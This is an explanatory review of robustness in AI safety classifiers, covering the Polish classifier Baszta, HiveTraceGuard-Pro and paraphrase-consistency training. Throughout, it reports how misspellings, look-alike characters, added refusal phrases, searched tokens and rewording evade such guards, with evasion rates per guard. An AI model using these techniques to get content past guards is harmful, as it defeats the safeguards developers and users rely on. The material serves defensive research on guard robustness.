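# Training safety classifiers to withstand altered inputs, and aligning their representations with the model they protect

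## Safety classifiers, altered inputs and how robustness is measured

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that judges whether a language model's input or output text is safe. Developers add guards to chatbots and other AI systems because a language model's own training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. The language model that a guard screens is called the protected model. The two are usually separate, so a developer can update the guard without retraining the protected model.

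A safety classifier, or guard, may miss a harmful text after a few words are misspelled or a sentence is reworded, even if it would have flagged the original and the meaning is still clear to a reader. Such a change is called an alteration, or perturbation. Two families of defence are meant to keep perturbations from changing the guard's verdict. One trains the guard on deliberately altered text. The other uses hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a network computes for each piece of text it reads. Some methods in this second family pull the hidden states of altered text towards those of the original, while others base the safety decision on the hidden states of the protected model.

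### From text to verdict

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards, sorts them by whether they act before the protected model reads the prompt, while it computes, or after it has written a response. An input guard can stop a harmful request before the model spends any computation on it, while an output guard can judge what the model wrote. Some systems combine the two. In a tiered design from *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the guard immediately blocks prompts with high harm scores, passes those with low scores, and reviews the response only when the prompt's score falls in between.

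Most guards are themselves language models, fine-tuned for safety classification. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then gives each token a hidden state and revises it layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. From the last of these hidden states it computes a score. In the standard design, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes as verdict-token prediction, the guard's output is the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the score compares the numbers (logits) that the network assigns to those two words. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. *SelfGrader* (2026) gives the rule in a form that fits nearly all guards:

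$$d(P) = \mathbf{1}\{s(P) > \tau\}$$

Here $s(P)$ is the score of prompt $P$, with higher values meaning more danger, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $d(P)=1$ means the guard blocks the prompt. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), a small guard for Russian and English, chooses the label with the larger of two logits, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "unsafe".

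Guards differ in how much computation they do before giving a verdict. Some write out a chain of reasoning first. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guards with and without reasoning on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. Probes, which are small classifiers that take another model's hidden states as input, are among the guards that compute least.

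### Why a guard misses what the protected model understands

A character-level alteration changes spelling, spacing or symbols but leaves the words recognisable. Examples include dropped or swapped letters, characters borrowed from another alphabet and invisible characters. A paraphrase changes the words or sentence structure but keeps the meaning. Ciphers fit neither definition because a reader has to decode them first.

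Character-level alterations disrupt a classifier by changing how its tokeniser splits the text. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared five tokenisers and found that, at the same noise level, changes to characters disturbed the sequence of tokens 6 to 10 times as much as changes to whole words. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenisers that store whole words as single tokens are more fragile, because one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. A guard and the model it protects may use different tokenisers, so the same misspelling can fragment a word for one of them and barely change the tokens for the other.

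Splitting text into unusual tokens does not always destroy its meaning for a model. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on correctly spelled text split in unusual places. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. Models without instruction tuning could not produce fluent answers to such text. Because nothing was misspelled, the result applies only to tokenisation. It suggests why a protected model might cope where a guard does not, since the stronger models in the test were also more robust and many guards are small.

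Training data widens the gap, because a general-purpose model is trained on enormous amounts of untidy text, while a guard's safety training covers much less. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) points out that most available guards were trained on datasets derived from a single collection of conversations. If the examples are mostly well-formed English, training does not force the guard to score a misspelled request similarly to the correctly spelled version.

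Narrow data also makes a guard more likely to rely on surface cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that safe prompts in the training set of WildGuard, a widely used guard, were typically questions and harmful ones were typically commands. When they added words associated with the "safe" label to 683 harmful prompts, wrongful acceptances reached 20 for WildGuard and 135 for another guard, NemoGuard. They then subtracted the estimated influence of those words from WildGuard's score. This raised the share of harmful prompts it caught from 93.6% to 95.0% but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 69.2% to 65.1%, because the cues had also helped it classify some prompts correctly.

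Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a similar weakness in guards that judge responses and attributed it to training data. In one common training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". When a stock refusal phrase was added to harmful responses, a guard trained on that set switched its label from "harmful" to "unharmful" for 37.7% of them, compared with 0.7% when neutral sentences were added. For two guards trained on a wider variety of safe responses, the refusal phrase switched the label in about 5% of cases. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it.

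A paraphrase can therefore defeat a guard even when every token is an ordinary one, by removing the cues on which the guard depends.

The protected model can also misread altered inputs. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, put 300 harmful requests to five open models in seven written forms. The models misunderstood the request in fewer than 1% of responses with emoji or invisible characters, 6.3% with look-alike letters, 36.5% with heavy symbol substitution and 65.6% with encoded text. An alteration is most dangerous when the guard fails and the protected model still reads the request correctly. Maddula tested only models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may read more altered requests correctly, which would make more alterations dangerous.

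### Adversarial training and data augmentation

The simplest remedy is data augmentation. The developer applies fixed rules to the training examples, keeps their labels, and adds the altered copies to the training set. If $f_\theta$ is the guard with parameters $\theta$, $x$ a text, $y$ its correct label, $t$ a rule drawn from a fixed set $T$, and $L$ a loss that grows as the guard's score departs from the label, training on the altered copies minimises an average:

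$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \big[ L(f_\theta(t(x)), y) \big]$$

Adversarial training replaces the average over rules with the worst case. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on training language models this way, describes it as a min-max problem. Applied to a guard, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of allowed alterations of $x$, including $x$ itself. The inner step searches for the version of the text on which the current guard does worst. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that version. The guard then has different weaknesses, so the search has to start again. Suppose a guard errs on one of 20 versions of a request. An average over the 20 gives that error one-twentieth of the weight, while the worst-case objective gives it all of the weight.

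Augmentation takes far less compute, and it can also improve robustness to kinds of alteration that the added examples don't contain. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, the robustness score for character noise, where lower is better, improved from 0.30 to 0.17 whether the added examples contained character noise or word noise. If only the harmful examples contained misspellings, a guard could learn to treat misspelling itself as a sign of harm. Oblakov and colleagues applied their eight transformations to both harmful and harmless texts.

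The inner search is hard because text is discrete. An image's pixels can be changed by small amounts, and the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss grows fastest, shows how to change each one. Letters and words can't be changed gradually like this. A 20-word prompt with five permitted versions of each word has $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, possible forms. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, running the guard on each. It must also check that the meaning is unchanged, because otherwise the original label may be wrong and the guard may learn an error from the example.

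Gradients can be computed with respect to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. Continuous adversarial training changes those vectors directly, and latent adversarial training does the same to hidden states deeper in the network. Both methods are fast, but according to *MixAT*, most of the altered vectors don't correspond to any text a user could type. Methods that search over real text avoid this problem but need more computation. They can prepare difficult examples once, before training, or generate new ones as the model changes, which adapts better but takes even more computation.

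### Three meanings of representation alignment

Representation alignment is training that makes two sets of hidden states similar. Papers on guards use this idea, or something close to it, in three arrangements.

The guard itself may be the place where the alignment happens. The developer feeds it a plain text $x$ and an altered version $x'$, and adds a penalty on the distance between their hidden states:

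$$L(f_\theta(x'), y) + \lambda \, \lVert h_\theta(x') - h_\theta(x) \rVert^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls the two states together. If they match, the layers above them produce the same verdict. The method needs access only to the guard. Some variants leave most of the guard unchanged, such as Gamma-Guard, which adds small trainable modules to correct disturbed states. If $\lambda$ is too large, training can also merge the states of texts that look alike but mean different things.

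Alignment inside the protected model instead aims to make a disguised harmful request produce hidden states like those of the plain request, so that the model's existing tendency to refuse takes effect. This approach may involve no separate guard. The developer must be able to change the protected model's weights or internal computation, which rules out models available only through a remote service.

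A guard may also take its input from the protected model's hidden states. This need not involve aligning their representations, since the guard only reads what the model has computed. The advantage is that both use the same representation of the text. If the model has recovered the meaning of a misspelled request, its hidden states should contain that meaning, and the guard should be able to detect it.

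This does not happen automatically. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, studied ordinary typing errors in three models. One typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, though the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. They then tested a probe that read Llama-3.1-8B's state at the end of each message. An average of 3.3 small typing errors per message reduced the share of malicious prompts it caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts on clean text. Yet an automated judge found that the models still understood the user's intent in 94.6% of altered pairs. Training the probe on altered text left a loss of 3.7 percentage points. Appending a short fixed text after the message and reading the state there left a loss of only 0.6 points, which shows that most of the loss came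 from where the probe read the state.

Probes can also depend on vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when lexical cues were removed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near zero means the probe almost always scores the harmless text higher.

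### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that a guard classifies correctly. It depends heavily on the test set. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) recorded a fall from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on unpublished ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful texts that it lets through.

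The evasion rate isolates the effect of an alteration by counting only the harmful texts that the guard flags in their plain form. It is the share of these that the guard passes once they are altered. Suppose a guard flags 80 of 100 plain harmful prompts, and after alteration misses 44, including the 20 that it missed before. Its miss rate on the altered prompts is 44%, and its evasion rate is 24 out of 80, or 30%. Neither rate takes account of how the protected model responds. Wang and colleagues therefore use the attack success rate, which counts an attempt only if it gets past the guard and the protected model also produces harmful content.

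The label flip rate is the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the guard's verdict. It can be computed without correct labels, but a low rate does not mean that a guard is accurate, since a guard that called everything safe would have a flip rate of zero. The rate also tends to rise with the number of paraphrases per text, and an average over all texts can hide where the flips occur. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guards and found flips in fewer than 1% of the texts that a guard had confidently scored as safe, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently scored as unsafe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) uses a related flip rate to measure the effect of adding retrieved documents to the guard's input. Verdicts on user queries flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those flips changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

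Summary scores can stay almost the same when error rates rise sharply. In the experiment by David and colleagues, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, while detection at the working threshold fell by 12 points. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's F1 on Russian requests fell only from 0.88 on clean text to 0.85 on altered text, while its false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 13.2%. F1 rises with the proportion of harmful texts in the test set, and the published error rates imply that this proportion was about 7% in the clean set and 43% in the altered one.

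Real traffic usually contains a much smaller proportion than either, so the false positive rate is decisive. For example, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful and altered and the other 999,000 are harmless. A new training method raises detection of the harmful prompts from 60% to 90%, but it also raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3%.

| | Before | After | Change |
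|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 600 | 900 | +300 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 | +19,980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 5.7% | 2.9% | −2.8 points |

Each additional harmful prompt caught comes with about 67 additional false alarms. If the false positive rate had stayed at 1%, the share of flags that were correct would have risen to 8.3%. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag, since a refusal is worse for a user than a second automated check.

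### How often guards fail on altered text

In one of the broadest tests of this problem, published in the *Findings* of EMNLP 2025, Bassani and Sanchez compared 15 systems. Thirteen were dedicated guards, including the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families, and the other two were a general-purpose Mistral model with two different prompts. The test set held 100 clearly unsafe English prompts and 100 safe ones as a control. The researchers altered only the key words of each prompt, using five kinds of typing error and six kinds of disguise that change the letters, spacing or order within a word. They also rewrote each unsafe prompt by hand to make the same request indirectly.

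The table gives miss rates for some of the 15 guards, with averages over all 15. For typing errors and disguised words, a prompt counts as missed if the guard passes at least one of its altered versions. The last two columns give false positive rates on the safe prompts.

| Guard | Plain, missed | Typing errors, missed | Disguised words, missed | Veiled wording, missed | Plain, false positives | Look-alike symbols, false positives |
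|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 44% | 50% | 34% | 1% | 43% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 64% | 39% | 0% | 13% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 0% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 1% | 92% |
| Average of all 15 | 7% | 31% | 42% | 30% | 1% | 43% |

These miss rates cover all 100 unsafe prompts, but they give a lower bound on the evasion rate, which is the share of initially flagged prompts that the classifier misses after the disguise. ShieldGemma 9B flagged 72 of the plain prompts and missed 64 of the 100 once their key words were disguised. It had already missed at most 28 of those 64 in plain form, so at least 36 of the 72 flagged prompts, or half, evaded it. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guard at the time, the lower bound is 31%.

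The Granite Guardian models missed very few altered harmful texts, but they also flagged 92% to 99% of harmless texts written with look-alike symbols, so they look robust only if safe prompts are left out of the test. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the models had learned to treat disguised words as unsafe regardless of content. In the most extreme case, which involved a cipher, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless, and the 8B version flagged none.

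The test used only a small number of blatant prompts, all in English, and guards of up to about 10 billion parameters. It did not check whether a protected model would have answered. Good results on such prompts are weak evidence of how a guard handles subtler ones. Later guards still miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones. In Oblakov and colleagues' September 2026 comparison, fifteen guards missed between 13% and 41% of altered harmful requests in Russian, with false positive rates between 3% and 24%. The team built the test set and used it while developing its own guard, so its guard's ranking deserves some caution.

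In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detection systems and recorded evasion rates that reached 100% in some cases.

Tests with fixed alterations also understate how often a particular guard can be evaded by a search that targets it. Bassani and Sanchez used an automated search to choose extra tokens for each prompt, and adding a single token evaded the guards 44.5% of the time on average. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B missed only 1% of the harmful prompts with typing errors, but it missed 8% when the search added one token and 93% when it added four.

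## Altered spelling: the Polish classifier Baszta

Baszta is a small safety classifier for Polish with two defences against character-level alterations. Its developers trained it partly on text with altered spelling, and they wrote a canonicaliser, a program that rewrites altered text into standard form before the classifier processes it. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the canonicaliser recovered about three quarters of the score lost to six kinds of alteration. The training's contribution is harder to establish.

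### The classifier and its training

Baszta is built on HerBERT, a Polish language model with 124 million parameters. The model condenses the text into one vector, and an added layer converts that vector into five probabilities, for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Each label has its own threshold, so a text can receive several labels, or none if it is classified as safe. Most other guards generate their verdict as a word.

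The training pool held 26,248 texts, of which 765 (2.9%) came from the altered half of a Polish safety benchmark. During training, a program also altered examples by changing diacritics (the marks on letters such as ą and ś), replacing letters with digits, adding typing errors and substituting look-alike letters from other alphabets. Górski and colleagues do not state what share of the examples the program altered.

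Augmentation made almost no difference on the developers' validation texts. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five labels, was 0.898 without augmentation, 0.900 with it and 0.896 with a more aggressive version.

The effect was larger on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts phrased as commands, a style that was rare in the training data. In an early comparison of base models, augmentation raised HerBERT's macro F1 on this set from 0.601 to 0.611. Among the alternatives, it raised XLM-RoBERTa's score from 0.158 to 0.211 and lowered Polish RoBERTa's from 0.282 to 0.269. In a separate comparison, a version with augmentation and a rebalanced training pool scored 0.603, while a version with neither scored 0.569. All of that gain came from the crime label, whose F1 rose from 0.675 to 0.985, while the average for the other four labels fell from 0.54 to 0.51. A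 classifier that labelled every prompt as crime would also score 0.985 on that label, because 505 of the 520 prompts carry it. The new version may therefore assign the label more often without recognising crime any better.

None of these comparisons used altered test prompts. Górski and colleagues did not run their alteration test on a version of Baszta trained without augmentation, so it is not known how much of Baszta's robustness comes from augmentation.

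Some of this robustness may come from the base model. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) trained HerBERT on 6,487 Polish texts without adding altered spelling. They then tested it on 900 texts and on copies with 1 to 20 random errors each, such as typos, missing diacritics and scanning mistakes. HerBERT's F1 for separating safe from unsafe text fell only from 0.927 to 0.913, while that of Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned on the same data, fell from 0.889 to 0.782. Enlarging the training set to about 150,000 ordinary texts, mainly by adding translated material, raised HerBERT's F1 on plain text to 0.935 but lowered it on altered text to 0.879.

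Baszta's training pool already contained 899 of the 900 plain texts and 765 of the 900 altered ones in this benchmark, which would otherwise have been a natural test. Baszta's score did not drop on the altered copies, but Górski and colleagues attribute this to memorisation and exclude the result from their claims.

### Rewriting text before classification

Baszta's canonicaliser replaces Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes with Latin letters, repairs odd spacing within words, shortens runs of repeated characters and converts digits that stand for letters back into those letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. Because it works on the text alone, a developer can add it without retraining the classifier.

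To test the canonicaliser, Górski and colleagues altered all 520 Gadzi Język prompts in six ways and classified each version with and without it. They used thresholds from a more balanced set of texts, which flagged 5.5% of safe texts and gave a macro F1 of 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. Thresholds fitted to Gadzi Język itself gave a higher macro F1 of 0.700 on those prompts, but they also made the classifier label every safe text as crime.

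| Alteration | Also used in training | Macro F1, no defence | Macro F1, canonicaliser | Flipped, no defence | Flipped, canonicaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Yes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | Yes | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Missing diacritics | Yes | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Inserted spaces | No | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | No | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
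| Heavy combination | Not in this form | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Mean | | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The alterations lowered macro F1 by 9.2 points on average, and the canonicaliser recovered 6.9 of them. It undid the look-alike letters completely. Repeated characters caused the largest drop, 20 points, of which the canonicaliser recovered 18. It was least effective against the heavy combination, where it recovered 8.3 of the 15.3 points lost. It does not restore missing diacritics, because removing them destroys information. For example, *sąd* ("court") becomes *sad* ("orchard").

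The flip figures count changes to individual labels. Each prompt has five labels, so a mean of 8.7% is about 226 changes among 2,600 decisions. Depending on how those changes were distributed, between 9% and 43% of prompts had at least one label change. The flip rate is also not an evasion rate, because a prompt that loses its hate label but keeps its crime label is still flagged, and some flips may add a label that was missing before.

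A few changed decisions can noticeably move macro F1, because each label supplies a fifth of the score but only 4 of the 520 prompts carry the vulgarity label and 18 the sexual-content label. The results have no confidence intervals, and small differences between alterations may be noise. The large recovery on repeated characters is less likely to be noise, because the flip rate also fell by almost four fifths.

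A more basic problem is that the same team wrote the alterations and the rules that reverse them. Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop" and say that it does not establish protection against an adaptive attacker. Perfect recovery from look-alike letters is unsurprising if the substitution and the repair use the same letters. HateCheck-PL, a Polish suite of hateful statements and harmless near-misses, was available as an outside test. On it, Baszta recognised 41% of the hateful statements with added spaces, compared with 54% of hateful statements overall. The developers wrote the canonicaliser because of this weakness, but they report its effect only on their own six alterations.

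The same table offers indirect evidence about the effect of training on altered text. Without the canonicaliser, the three alterations included in Baszta's training lowered its score by an average of 3.7 points, while inserted spaces and repeated characters, which were not included, lowered it by 14.4. Augmentation could explain this difference, but so could missing diacritics and a few foreign letters being milder changes.

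### Measuring the effect of training alone

Other developers have come closer to isolating that effect. Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard for Russian and English, on a dataset that included 38,729 altered texts (8.3% of the total), covering eight kinds of alteration. In an earlier version, they removed text typed with the wrong keyboard layout from the training set. Although the other kinds of alteration remained, the guard's miss rate on harmful requests typed that way rose from 35.7% to 62.6%.

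A guard trained on one version of an alteration can fail on a slightly different version. At one stage, the program that altered the training texts treated a few letters differently from the program that altered the test texts, and the guard missed 67.5% of the harmful requests with that alteration. After Oblakov and colleagues corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the altered examples, the released guard missed 12.5%. Other parts of the training had also changed, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the correction.

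David and colleagues, by contrast, recovered most of the detection their probe had lost by training it on text with typing errors. The two results are compatible because ordinary typos are random and resemble one another, so training on some prepares a classifier for others. A wrong keyboard layout replaces nearly every letter by a fixed rule, and a classifier not trained on that rule can recognise little of the text.

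To limit false alarms, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) alters harmless examples as well as harmful ones when training its multilingual guard, as Oblakov and colleagues did. The aim is to familiarise the guard with common disguises, not to teach it to decode arbitrary ones. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) likewise adds typing errors, character noise and digit-for-letter spellings to its training data.

Even with balanced training examples, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Oblakov and colleagues then tried six more rounds of added training data, but none reduced both false alarms and missed harmful requests. One round, designed to reduce false alarms, lowered the 26.2% to 22.2% but raised the share of altered harmful requests that the guard missed from 9.7% to 11.6%, and they rejected it. These experiments all used a model with 0.6 billion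 parameters, so a larger guard might handle the trade-off better.

Meta changed how its classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2 divides text into tokens, to counter manipulated spacing and words broken into fragments. The model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, lists this among the changes from the first version. The classifier is designed to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, and prompt injection, which tries to override a developer's instructions. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes an 86-million-parameter version trained on attacks in English and other languages, and a 22-million-parameter version for developers who need only English and have little computing power.

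If spaced-out and normal versions of a word produce similar tokens, the classifier needs fewer examples of odd spacing. The change would not by itself correct a word with the wrong letters. Meta's list of changes includes no figure for the effect of the new tokenisation. The second version also had more training data and a different training objective, so an overall improvement can't be credited to tokenisation.

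### Training or normalisation

Normalisation is easier to add than augmentation. It takes little computation, needs no labelled examples and can be updated in minutes when a new disguise appears. Augmentation requires another training run, though a small guard may not need a long one. The full run for HiveTraceGuard-Pro took about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, and altered texts made up less than a tenth of the data. Finding a data mixture that doesn't raise false alarms takes more work than the training run, because it requires repeated testing. After training, however, augmentation adds nothing to the time each verdict takes.

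In principle, normalisation should also reduce false alarms on harmless text with altered spelling, if it restores the plain spelling before the guard classifies the text. In the 15-guard comparison, the Granite Guardian models flagged nearly all harmless text containing look-alike symbols. Baszta's test can't confirm that normalisation avoids this problem because Gadzi Język contains no safe prompts.

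A rule written for one language can damage text in another. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones is reasonable in a Polish word with a single Cyrillic letter, but it would garble a Ukrainian quotation and be useless for a guard that has to read Russian. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, includes a cleaning step that removes accents. In Polish, that step would erase most diacritics. Even the rule for repeated characters must keep ordinary double letters, as in "Anna".

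A longer list of replacements isn't necessarily safer. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared two lists of look-alike characters as a defence for AI-text detectors. A hand-picked list of 47 pairs reversed 61.8% of the substitutions, while the full list from the Unicode standard removed 98.0%. Yet the full list did not restore detection, and it made four of nine detectors wrongly flag unaltered human writing as AI-generated more often, which the short list did not. Invisible characters were much easier to handle, since removing them restored 97% of the documents exactly. Safety guards may respond differently, but the experiment shows why a developer should test a normaliser on ordinary text and not just count the characters it repairs.

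Neither defence copes well with alterations that its developers did not anticipate. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured this for filters that clean the input of a model choosing between named options. Attacks using unusual Unicode characters succeeded 34.9% of the time without a filter, 23.7% with a filter fixed before the test, and 1.5% with a filter written with knowledge of the attacks. Baszta's canonicaliser resembles the informed filter, so its results are best read as an estimate of performance on known alterations. Augmentation has the same weakness, as HiveTraceGuard-Pro failed on the keyboard layout missing from its training.

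Normalisation and training on altered text can work together, provided the training texts are not themselves normalised. *DeBERTa-ConPara* at first normalised both the training texts and the texts to be judged, but this removed the altered examples the detector was supposed to learn from. It now normalises only when the detector is in use, as does Baszta. Baszta's canonicaliser removes the alterations it recognises, and training on altered text gives the classifier some chance of handling the rest, including missing diacritics, which no simple rule can restore.

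Neither defence is designed to handle rewording. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed between 8% and 14% of harmful requests under the five spelling alterations in its test that it had been trained on, but it missed 30.7% when the same requests were put into informal language, which its augmentation did not include. An informal request may contain no misspellings for a canonicaliser to repair.

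## Paraphrase: training guards to score equivalent answers alike

To withstand rewording, a guard has to score answers with the same meaning alike. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research present a training method for this. They use a language model to paraphrase an answer several times, score each paraphrase with the guard, and train the guard to make the scores more alike. The method needs no safety labels because the training target comes from the guard's own scores.

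Earlier in 2025, Pinneri and Louizos had measured how much guards' scores vary between paraphrases in *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*, but they offered no remedy. In an example from the later paper, a guard scored one refusal 0.98 and another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", 0.41. These scores are probabilities that an answer is safe, the reverse of the convention in the threshold formula given earlier, so a guard flags an answer that scores below 0.5.

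### Making the paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos used the prompts in ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered the prompts and then paraphrased each answer, with instructions to keep its meaning and tone. The same model checked whether each paraphrase meant the same as the original, and the researchers discarded those that failed the check.

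They checked this judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as equivalent, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent. Most of its mistakes were near misses, since 94% of the accepted pairs were rated at least 3. Accepting only verdicts the judge gave with a probability of at least 98% raised the share of equivalent pairs to 92%, but just 24 pairs passed that test. With a cut-off of 95%, which the researchers describe as optional, the share was 83%.

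Each pair wrongly accepted as paraphrases trains the guard to give two different meanings the same score. One published example treats "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in". Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B scored the first sentence 0.90 and the second 0.21. Training moved the scores closer together, to 0.44 and 0.12, but the guard now flagged the first sentence, which reads like ordinary security advice.

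Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked two sets of paraphrases by hand, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement, to rule out faulty paraphrases as the cause of the variation. The scores still varied. Llama Guard 3 8B gave one refusal, a casual change of subject, an average score of 0.98 across many prompts, but for at least one prompt its score differed by 0.99 from that of a standard refusal.

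### A shared target for each set

Suppose an answer has $n$ versions, and the guard gives version $i$ the score $p_i$. From these scores the developer computes a single target, $\hat{p}$, and trains the guard to minimise the average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

This L1 loss adds up absolute differences, so it gives much less weight to the score furthest from the target than a squared loss would. The training program recomputes $\hat{p}$ from the guard's current scores at every step, so the target moves as the guard changes. Pinneri and Louizos froze the guard's original weights and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, for four passes through the data on one graphics processor.

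The researchers compared three targets: the mean score, the median score and a "skew-aware" target they designed. For example, if five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90, the guard classifies the first four as unsafe and the last as safe. The mean is 0.29, higher than four of the five scores, and the median is 0.15.

The skew-aware rule first converts each score to a logit, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The five logits are −2.20, −1.99, −1.73, −1.39 and 2.20. It then computes Bowley's skewness from the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the sorted list:

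$$B = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1} = \frac{-1.99 - 1.39 + 3.47}{-1.39 + 1.99} \approx 0.15$$

If the value is positive, the scores trail off towards the high end (right skew), and the rule chooses a low target, such as the 25th percentile. If it is negative, the scores trail off towards the low end (left skew), and the rule chooses a high target, such as the 75th percentile. If the set is roughly symmetric, the rule chooses a target slightly below the middle, at about the 40th percentile.

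Pinneri and Louizos do not state how large the skewness must be for a set to count as skewed. If a skewness of 0.15 is enough, the target in the example is the 25th percentile, 0.12. If not, it is the 40th percentile, about 0.14. Either target is close to the four low scores, so training lowers the 0.90 score towards them.

The researchers attribute right skew to a few high outliers, but outliers have little effect on Bowley's formula. With five scores, the quartiles are the second, third and fourth, so replacing the top score of 0.90 with 0.21 would leave the skewness at 0.15. The percentile the rule uses depends on the spacing of the middle scores.

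The rule can also make the guard less safe. Reversing the example gives scores of 0.10, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, with a skewness of −0.15. If that counts as left-skewed, the target is 0.88. If the answer is harmful, the guard has flagged only one of its five wordings, and training pushes it to pass that one too. The rule is conservative when most scores are low or the set is balanced, but otherwise its target follows the lenient majority of scores.

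### Why averaging drifts towards "safe"

Training towards the mean made guards very consistent, but partly by raising their scores overall. Some guards no longer scored any answer in the confidently unsafe range (0 to 0.25). A low flip rate can hide this kind of failure.

The original guards' flip rates suggest a cause, since they were far higher for confidently unsafe answers than for confidently safe ones. Sets of low (unsafe) scores therefore tend to contain high outliers that raise the mean, while few sets of high (safe) scores contain low outliers that lower it. As a result, averaging raises the targets for many unsafe answers and lowers them for few safe ones.

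Outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the median ignores a single outlier but had a similar effect on the larger guards. The balance of the data may also matter, because the guards scored most answers as safe and each guard uses the same weights to score every answer. Raising all scores is an easy way to bring the lower scores in a safe set closer to the rest, but it also raises the scores of unsafe answers.

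The skew-aware rule counteracts the drift by giving right-skewed and symmetric sets low targets. Scores were less consistent after this training than after training towards the mean. Among answers with ambiguous scores, between 0.25 and 0.75, the flip rate was 29% for the larger guards and 32% for the smaller ones, compared with 14% and 3% after training towards the mean. But the skew-aware target raised accuracy by 2% to 3% in relative terms, while the mean and the median each lowered it by about 1%.

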